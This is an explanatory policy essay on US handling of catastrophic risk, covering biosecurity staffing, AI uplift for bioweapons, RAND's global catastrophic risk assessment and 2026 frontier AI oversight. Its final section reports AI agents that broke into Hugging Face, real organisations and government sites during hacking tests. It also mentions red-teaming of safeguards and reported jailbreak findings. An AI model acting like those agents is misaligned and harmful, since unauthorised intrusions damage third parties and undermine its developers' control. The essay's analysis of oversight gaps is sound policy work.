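President Obama's National Security Council set up a health security and biodefence unit in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, merged it into a larger unit that also covered weapons proliferation. When Covid-19 arrived, Beth Cameron, the unit's first head, argued that closing it had slowed the response. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged unit, answered that the experts were still there and that the change had removed duplication. President Biden restored a separate unit in 2021. Congress then created a White House pandemic office,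 which opened in 2023.

By early 2025, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to three former officials cited in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The team shrank quickly after Trump returned to office. The White House removed everyone from the pandemic office, and two former officials said it also closed the National Security Council's health security unit. At times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little biosecurity expertise. The White House revived the pandemic office in spring 2026, as Ebola spread in Africa.

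A White House official gave a different account, saying that the administration had a "clear and ongoing" commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks and had been developing policy for more than a year, including in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The official did not answer questions about the staffing changes but criticised what the larger team had produced, including a Biden-era policy from 2024 designed to make companies screen buyers of genetic material that could be used in a weapon. The official called that policy inadequate and technically limited, despite the staff assigned to it.

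A large staff doesn't guarantee a good policy, but the replacement Trump ordered for the screening policy had still not appeared a year after its August 2025 deadline. A former official who had recently worked on outbreak policy said the White House had "kneecapped" its ability to make lasting policy. Paul Friedrichs, the retired Air Force general who led the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared.

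Most of the former officials spoke anonymously, and some had lost influence in the changes they criticised. But two of the three who described the team's size had worked for both presidents, which makes a purely partisan explanation less likely. The missed deadline is also easier to verify than a general claim about preparedness. By August 2026 there were signs of renewed interest, including recent briefings on biological risk between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies.

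### How AI entered biodefence

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container of a dozen test tubes into the office building beside the West Wing. He told officials that the ingredients inside could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe (Hersman and Nelson, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, 2026).

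This was a vivid way to get a new risk onto a crowded agenda, but it was limited as evidence because Casagrande was an expert. His test tubes couldn't show what an untrained person would manage, or how much the chatbot had added to what they could find elsewhere.

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Homeland Security to examine how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The department's 2024 report recommended that agencies agree on a common approach, that people who report dangerous weaknesses get some protection from prosecution, and that government and industry write guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data.

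In Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, called every threat it handled "low probability, but high impact". The office concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because AI was further along in those fields, while the Department of Energy wrote a classified report on nuclear weapons. DHS was thus ranking threats partly by how soon AI might affect them. Callahan said that studying the subject had made her "more sanguine" because weapons were still physically hard to make, and she did not ask for new legal powers.

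In an interview with FedScoop, a DHS official repeated a common comparison: using ChatGPT is like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, who might later become a graduate student. She thought that within three to five years AI might help people turn designs into physical weapons. This was a judgement rather than a measurement, like the private estimates of CDC's advisers in 1976, but she made it publicly and gave a time frame, so others can check it.

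In 2026 Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Biden's homeland security adviser from 2021 to 2025, discussed with Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department lawyer, a report she had written at Harvard. In the discussion, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, she said that work that once needed a doctorate and a secret government laboratory could now be done with "a laptop and an AI account". She admitted that officials had not handled an earlier advance in gene editing well, and argued that the country was unprepared for the risks it already faced.

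Goldsmith asked how much AI increased a lone attacker's capabilities but said she could not quantify the effect. Her main proposals don't depend heavily on the answer. She wanted a national early-warning system for new pathogens, a faster way to identify who was behind an attack, and agreements with drug companies made before a crisis. The warning system and the drug company agreements would also help against a natural pandemic, so they could be worth funding even if AI added little to the threat. The lack of an estimate is a bigger problem for measures aimed only at AI, such as restricting what models may answer.

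Hersman and Nelson, both specialists in such weapons, thought governments and companies had become too focused on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and paid too little attention to states, organised groups and chemical weapons. A safety test built around one scenario may miss the others, much as Britain's influenza plan did not account for a coronavirus.

### Testing whether AI helps novices

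Until 2026, most of the evidence on whether AI could aid bioterrorism came from written tests. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, collected the results. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model later outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. In a planning exercise at Anthropic, one employee using the company's model scored 91%. Anthropic treated 80% as a sign of substantially higher risk, but the average score was below that level.

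Such tests measure knowledge and planning, but Callahan's reassurance was based on the difficulty of the physical work. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with that work in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. Half could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the success rate.

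This trial is better evidence than an expert's demonstration, and it counts against the claim that a laptop and an AI account were enough in 2025. But it can't rule out a smaller effect, because only about nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. It also didn't test trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they can already do the physical work, or a group that could keep trying for years.

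The models have also improved since then, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models. In the most striking newer result, published in *Science* in August 2026, researchers used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria rather than people. They were specialists with a laboratory, so their success shows what AI can add to expertise but doesn't settle whether it helps novices. Scientists still disagree about how serious the risk is and how soon it might arrive. Trials take months to run and publish, and by then companies have usually replaced the models tested.

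## The US attempt to assess six global catastrophes together

US biodefence officials ranked possible terrorist weapons. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, asking for a much broader comparison that covered hazards as different as supervolcanoes and emerging technologies.

### What the 2022 Act required

The Act put the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, an earlier Senate bill would have given the work to a committee, which would also have reported on whether the government's plans to keep operating were adequate for each risk.

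The first task was an assessment, due by 23 December 2023. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires it to include expert estimates of the combined catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The second task was a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, even if critical infrastructure stops working for a long time. Officials must add the strategy to each of the plans that coordinate federal departments in an emergency, then test it in a national exercise.

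RAND announced its assessment for DHS in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) described their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, as a foundation for meeting the Act's other requirements. It is unclear whether officials have since completed the strategy or the exercise.

DHS had already compared national risks in its Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, which covered about two dozen events that might happen within the next few years, from floods and pandemics to nuclear terrorism. Analysts estimated how often each might occur and how much harm it would do, but DHS published only general findings. RAND's researchers had to consider much more extreme events over a longer period, and did not put those events on a common numerical scale.

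### RAND's framework and findings

Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They asked how each one could lead to a catastrophe, what harm it would do, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change over the next ten years, and what people could do about it.

The US assessment covered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. It included the last three because an event could stop society from functioning while killing relatively few people. Its categories for deaths run from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more", which separates disasters that would all fall into the UK register's top band.

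The researchers also rated how well people understand what would happen after each kind of disaster. They had medium confidence in knowledge of how societies recover from catastrophes, because there are some historical examples. They had low confidence in knowledge of what would turn a catastrophe into the collapse of civilisation, or whether people could recover from that. Low confidence means only that the estimate could easily change, so planners should not read it as low probability.

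The main findings were:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Change over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but incomplete records and poor monitoring | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | About every 100 years for a 30 m object, 100,000 years for 300 m and 10 million years for 3 km | Geological records and telescope observations | Constant or decreasing |
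| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades and tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones or laboratory accidents | Increasing |
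| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |

Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk was rising. Human activity has the least effect on supervolcanoes and asteroids, which are also the two hazards with the best records. For the other four, past frequency is a poor guide because people are changing the conditions that produce the risk.

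A chart in the report plots the quality of evidence against the geographic extent of the consequences. It shows thirteen examples rather than six, which is useful because one hazard can require several kinds of planning. Small, medium and large asteroids appear separately, as do natural and intentional pandemics. AI appears once for its effects on existing risks and once as unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities whose goals conflict with human interests. The researchers placed the examples by judgement, so the distances between them have no numerical meaning.

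The researchers thought FEMA and other agencies could start organising responses with familiar methods where consequences are regional and the evidence is good. Better evacuation plans, for instance, would help with a small asteroid, the local effects of a supervolcano or a limited nuclear attack. For other risks, governments would need new institutions and methods. The researchers found little evidence for estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic, and thought that threats such as general AI could only be described through scenarios. They also thought AI could transform civilisation worldwide.

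The US assessment recommends developing plans when adequate evidence supports a risk assessment, and otherwise doing more research and looking for strategies that work reasonably well across many possible futures. Food stockpiles, for example, could help after a nuclear war or a large eruption, while a spacecraft for deflecting asteroids helps with only one hazard. This is sensible advice for spending money under uncertainty, but an agency could use the first part to justify delaying plans for AI until the evidence improved, which might be too late.

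### The case against comparing probabilities

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not basing the comparison on probabilities. The first was that evidence is scarce. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and mostly prehistoric, and scientists don't fully understand the processes that could produce extreme climate change. Structured surveys of experts can sometimes fill such gaps, but the researchers doubted that surveys would work for risks this new or poorly understood.

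Their second reason was that the hazards arise in very different ways. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but a nuclear war depends on decisions leaders have not yet made. The researchers thought comparing the hazards mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they described how each risk might unfold, so that planners could see which steps were well understood and where someone might intervene.

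The report's numbers partly support this choice. A supereruption has an estimated yearly chance of 0.0067%, or about 0.03% over five years and 0.2% over thirty. That makes it about 670 times as likely in any year as a 3 km asteroid impact. Both estimates come from physical records, so the comparison is meaningful even if each is somewhat wrong.

There is no comparable record for AI. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The median was also 5% in an identical survey in 2016, and 2% in a similar one in 2019. A separate group of 80 people estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. Only 32 of them had expertise in AI. Many had studied existential risk, and may have entered that field because they already thought the danger was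 high.

Even weak estimates can help with a rough ranking. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, spread evenly over the 26 years from 2024, is about 0.2% a year, roughly 30 times the estimated chance of a supereruption. The group's estimate would have to be more than about 30 times too high for an AI catastrophe to be the less likely of the two. The comparison doesn't establish which would do more harm, because a "catastrophe" in the survey might be much less severe than a supereruption.

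Adding the risks together is less useful, although Congress asked for a combined estimate. The law requires estimates for individual threats only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible", but it makes no such exception for the total. RAND's list of its tasks does not include a total. Using the report's figures, supereruptions and 300 m asteroids contribute a little over 0.2% to the 30-year total. Nuclear war alone would contribute about 38% if its chance this century is 80% and the yearly chance is constant, but almost nothing if its chance is negligible. Not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, but the total would still depend almost entirely on the least certain estimates.

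A common scale would be more useful for setting budgets and for later checks. Without one, an official with $100 million to spend can learn from RAND's report that the evidence is weak for AI and better for supervolcanoes, but not which risk deserves more of the money. The conclusion that global catastrophic risk is rising is also hard to test. If a future team also publishes no overall estimate, it won't be able to tell whether the risk has doubled or halved.

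A better compromise would have been to publish a wide probability range for each scenario beside a grade for the evidence. Kaplan and Garrick argued that scarce data makes an explicit probability more necessary, and that applies here. Readers might remember the middle of the range and ignore the grade. That is a real risk, but the report's table already gives a range from negligible to over 80% for nuclear war, which few readers could mistake for a precise forecast.

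### No response measures for AI

For each hazard, Willis and colleagues listed ways to make it less likely, interrupt it once it begins, limit the damage and recover from it. For AI, they listed only ways to make a catastrophe less likely or interrupt it, including safer development, a pause in development, human oversight, and the ability to change a system or restore an earlier version. They left damage limitation blank and marked response and recovery "not applicable", because AI could cause a catastrophe in too many undefined ways.

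This is hard to reconcile with their main finding about AI, that it amplifies existing dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. If an AI model helped someone create a pandemic, doctors would need the same vaccines and hospitals as in any other pandemic, and the report lists response measures for pandemics. The researchers also wrote that stronger civil defence and government capacity could help with many, possibly all, of the six hazards.

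The assessment also listed very speculative measures for other risks, including untested ideas for supervolcanoes such as catching erupted material with "stratospheric tents or sky bots". Even without knowing exactly how an AI system would cause a catastrophe, responders could at least plan how to communicate if they could not trust their computer networks, or how to run water and power systems by hand.

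The gap matters because prevention may fail. FEMA mainly handles response and recovery, and under RAND's list it would have almost nothing to do about AI. Yet the 2022 Act requires officials to prepare to meet people's basic needs after any catastrophic incident.

### The missing National Risk Register

In March 2025 President Trump ordered a different kind of assessment, a National Risk Register. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave the national security adviser 240 days, until 13 November 2025, to coordinate its development. The register must quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and their users. Officials must use the numbers to inform intelligence work, federal budget priorities, and investment by states and companies, and must revise the register at least every four years.

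Unlike RAND's report, a register helps leaders assign responsibility for each risk, but one written for busy managers can easily leave out the rarest catastrophes. In HS Today's *Advancing Homeland Security Risk Governance*, a former DHS official listed the risks that should top such a register for the following three to five years. The list included natural hazards, cyber attacks, public health crises and an inadequate workforce, but not nuclear war, asteroids or AI.

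The register in the order also has a narrower scope than the 2022 Act. Because it focuses on infrastructure, it would probably include a solar storm that damaged the power grid, but it might cover a pandemic mainly as a problem for the workers who keep the grid running. The phrase "natural and malign" also makes it unclear whether the register covers accidents. A laboratory leak or an AI system that causes damage its developers did not intend is neither natural nor malign.

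By early October 2026, almost eleven months after the deadline, the government did not appear to have published the register. A version may exist internally, because the order required officials to coordinate the register's development but not to publish it. The order did require them to publish a resilience strategy, which was due in June 2025 and came out a year late. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) still described the register as something to be implemented.

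In the strategy, the administration called for risk estimates based on "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This could stop departments from using an implausible worst case to win funding, a fault Mueller and Stewart saw in counterterrorism. But an extreme scenario is not necessarily speculative. Geologists have good evidence that a supereruption could happen, while even a modest accident with a new technology may be speculative because nobody has seen one. The strategy sets no test for which unlikely events are realistic enough to include.

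The strategy names only one of RAND's six hazards, AI, and presents it as a technology to build and use rather than as a source of risk. The White House also rejected the existing "all-hazards" approach, which relies on plans that work for many kinds of emergency, in favour of investment in measured risks. For rare catastrophes, RAND advised nearly the reverse, favouring measures that help with several hazards when probabilities are very uncertain. Dropping general plans before the register provides better estimates would leave less protection against such catastrophes.

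The administration argued that federal agencies should concentrate on events too large for any state to handle alone. All the catastrophes in RAND's report fit that description, so this part of the policy could give them more attention if officials included them in the register.

### Small probabilities in US regulation

Other federal agencies have analysed risk for longer. RAND's *Institutional Risk Analysis Maturity at the U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2025) compared DHS with four of them, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had developed their methods over the past 50 years. These agencies must often decide how much weight to give a small chance of disaster when they write a rule or approve a project.

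Agencies estimate the costs and benefits of major rules under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. Under the 2003 version, agencies should include a formal numerical analysis of uncertainty when a rule's yearly effects reach $1 billion. If analysts cannot estimate a benefit, they can use a break-even calculation like Mueller and Stewart's. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000.

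Discounting, which gives future losses less weight than present ones, can matter as much as a catastrophe's probability. The 2003 circular uses yearly rates of 3% and 7%, though analysts can also show results at a lower rate for effects on future generations. A $1 trillion loss a century from now counts as about $1.2 billion today at 7%, $52 billion at 3%, and $138 billion at 2%.

Courts have also allowed agencies to treat some small probabilities as zero. Many of these cases concern the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), an appeals court accepted a review of a planned nuclear plant that omitted the consequences of the most severe type of accident, because such an accident was so unlikely.

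A later case concerned emergency planning at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had declined to consider how an earthquake might complicate the response to a radiation release, because it thought the two were very unlikely to coincide. A divided appeals court upheld that decision in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986). In 2011 an earthquake and the tsunami it caused led to the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, and residents had to evacuate through the disaster area. When one event can cause the other, treating them as independent makes the combination look far less likely than it is.

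The same court was stricter in *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), a case about storing used nuclear fuel. It held that an agency must consider both the probability and the consequences of an accident, and can skip analyzing the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. The court did not set a number for "effectively zero", so agencies still have some discretion.

Another line of cases concerns the risk to each person. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned a workplace limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the government had not first shown a significant risk. The lead opinion said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol vapour might well be.

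Such examples work for cancers, which strike people separately, but can mislead when everyone could die at once. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 340 million Americans. Each person's yearly risk is only one in a million, which an agency might dismiss, yet the expected loss is 340 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, a round figure close to those US agencies use, preventing the event would be worth $3.4 billion a year. A cut-off based on expected loss, rather than on probability alone, would keep this event in the analysis.

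Reformers have tried to make agencies give such events more weight. In 1986 the White House Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes in environmental reviews if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The council withdrew its regulations in 2025. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided that year, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a review should cover. An agency can still study a remote catastrophe, but opponents of a project will find it harder to force an agency to do so.

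The budget office revised Circular A-4 in 2023, lowering the standard discount rate to 2% and allowing analysts to account for people's aversion to risk. That would have let them count a small chance of ruin as worse than a certain loss of the same average size. In January 2025 Trump ordered the office to restore the 2003 version.

Cass Sunstein, who had criticised Cheney's one percent doctrine, proposed a more limited form of precaution in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). He argued that officials can sometimes reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, particularly when they cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it does not cost too much. These conditions rule out many extreme policies, but officials must still decide when a probability is too uncertain to use, and two agencies could easily disagree about that after reading the same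 expert survey.

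## Frontier AI as a government risk, 2023 to 2026

RAND's researchers found too little data to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Officials still had to make decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and between 2023 and 2026 they mostly made them in response to particular models and incidents.

### Who took up the subject in 2023

Tantum Collins worked on AI in the national security team of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and had also worked at the AI company DeepMind. In an interview, *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he described how the US government had divided up the subject, but warned that he had seen only a small part of it.

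Some of the most serious AI risks fell within work that agencies already did. Many officials had worried about cyber attacks and biological threats for years before anyone connected those threats with AI, so they only needed persuading that AI might make such attacks easier. Collins thought that by 2023 almost all of these officials had AI risk "top of mind".

Nobody had ranked the risks to arrive at this division of labour. Collins said White House staff did not score problems by how important, neglected and solvable they were, as some charitable foundations do. Officials might reduce a catastrophic risk without ever describing their work that way.

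No office was responsible for AI as a whole either. Collins listed several teams in the science office, a technology team at the National Security Council, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The science office tended to work on long-term plans, while the Council's staff were closer to senior leaders' decisions but more reactive. He blamed the lack of a coordinator partly on AI's generality, which cut across the usual divisions of government, and partly on its novelty. The government had played little part in the previous decade of progress in machine learning.

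This arrangement works badly for loss of control over AI systems. A hacking tool clearly falls to a cyber agency and a recipe for a virus to a biodefence office, but no agency has spent decades preparing for software that acts against its operators' wishes.

How experts presented a risk also affected whether officials listened. Collins advised experts to use concrete language and link their concerns to those officials already had, such as competition with China. For example, an expert could present AI safety research as a source of national prestige. He admitted that this lowered the quality of the argument a little. It may win attention for a neglected risk, but a danger that is hard to link to rivalry with China will then get less attention than its size deserves.

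### The British and American testing institutes

Collins thought clearer benchmarks and standards were close to a "no-brainer". In late 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. They are now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its ministers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Both departments also promote the AI industry, which may help the institutes get companies to cooperate but gives the departments' leaders a reason to dislike bad news.

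The institutes' staff measure what models can do in fields such as hacking and biology. They also red-team the models, which means trying to get round the safeguards against misuse. Companies give them access voluntarily, often before launch. Anthropic, a leading US developer, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, AISI and private groups before launching its Fable 5 model. They and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests.

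Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model or stop its release. Their influence depends on whether companies and ministers act on what they find. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) described CAISI as the US government's deepest source of AI expertise, which most other agencies sorely lack, and wanted voluntary reviews of new models to start there. But when the White House set up such reviews in June 2026, it gave the main decision to an intelligence agency.

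### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A preview version found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic first released the model to about 50 organisations. Some, including Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, used it to fix flaws in their own software before attackers could find them.

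Major companies with early access then warned that the model could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that administration officials began to signal interest in tighter control after those warnings. The White House also reportedly delayed a wider rollout, citing a shortage of computing power as one reason.

Officials disagreed about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must for medicines. An early draft of an executive order would have made government vetting mandatory. A later draft made it voluntary but asked for 90 days of access before release. In late May the White House invited leading AI executives to a signing, then abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

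President Trump signed the final version on 2 June. In the opening lines of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

1. A developer submits a new model to the government.
2. Officials measure its hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
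3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency led the design, while NIST had only a consulting role. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) described the cut from 90 days to 30 as a compromise between security officials and opponents of regulation. It also noted that the order had no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

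David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could complete the review during their other preparations without delaying a launch. He expected the review to apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The 30 days mainly give officials time to assess a model. Most software makers would see the model only afterwards, at the same time as the trusted partners, so how long they have to fix their software depends on the length of that second stage.

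The benchmark works like the asteroid groups' action thresholds, but it is secret, whereas astronomers published theirs years before they needed them. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold and keeps details of dangerous abilities from attackers. But it also prevents outside specialists from checking whether the NSA chose a sensible threshold.

### Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

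Ten days after the order, the government restricted two Anthropic models by other means. It then asked Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, to limit the release of its next model:

| Model | Restriction | Basis | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | A licence for access by any foreign national | Letter from the Commerce Department under export law | 12 to 30 June, with exemptions for some US organisations from 26 June |
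| Anthropic's Fable 5 | The same | The same letter | 12 to 30 June |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A preview for government-approved customers only | A request from the White House, with no legal order | From 26 June |

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

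*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

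The lawyers found the letter new in both its reach and its reasoning. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

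The executive order ruled out mandatory licensing only under the order itself, and it left the Commerce Department's other powers unchanged. A developer that read the order on 2 June as a promise of voluntary oversight would have been proved wrong within two weeks.

#### The evidence behind the letter

According to public reports that Mayer Brown cites, the government acted after a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found it revealed a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. In its view, recalling every model with a weakness this narrow would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

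Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government never published its own evidence. Officials with an unverified report of a serious weakness also had some reason to act first and investigate later. If Anthropic's account is right, however, this was a damaging false alarm. Hundreds of millions of people were using Fable, and those using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost access too. The first exemptions, two weeks later, went to organisations that operate and protect critical infrastructure.

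On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. These were general promises rather than a test that either model had passed, so they gave other developers little guidance on how to avoid similar controls.

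Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. After the June order, a Cato Institute analyst had warned that a government role in choosing early users could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the export letter, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the evidence is secret and the standards are unpublished.

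#### OpenAI's limited release

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners but did not order it to, according to a source cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

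OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

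Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration barred the model's public release, a stronger claim than OpenAI's description. The difference matters legally because a company can refuse a request. In practice, refusing would have been risky, because OpenAI had just seen its competitor switch off two products after a letter from the Commerce Department. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

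### A finished framework that nobody outside could read

The agencies finished the voluntary testing framework at about the 60-day deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 4 August 2026). That was quick compared with Trump's overdue National Risk Register.

The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

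The last question affects Britain directly. AISI has tested American models before their launch, and its value to ministers depends on that early access. If the US government wants to be the only outside body with access to a model for the first 30 days, British testers would start at least a month after American ones. A company that gave AISI a model earlier might then break a rule that AISI's testers could not read.

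### The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The summer's most serious incident occurred while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident did not involve a public release.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A government that relied on these companies would have learned of the attack from Hugging Face three days after it ended, and could not have learned who was responsible from OpenAI until at least seven days after it ended. METR, a research organisation that evaluates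 AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Anthropic took longer to discover its incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. It announced a fourth incident in September. That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

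In these cases the companies controlled most of the evidence. Health ministries must report serious outbreaks within 24 hours, but no federal law set a similar deadline for an AI company whose own system had attacked someone. A deadline alone would not have helped during the first week after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack. The company also needed records of its agents' actions and staff to review them promptly.

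The voluntary framework would not have caught the problem either, because officials review a model before its release, and these agents caused the damage while the company was still testing them. Nine days after the attack, Leicht and Phillips-Robins argued that reviews before release miss some of the most serious future risks because these may come from companies' internal use of their own systems.

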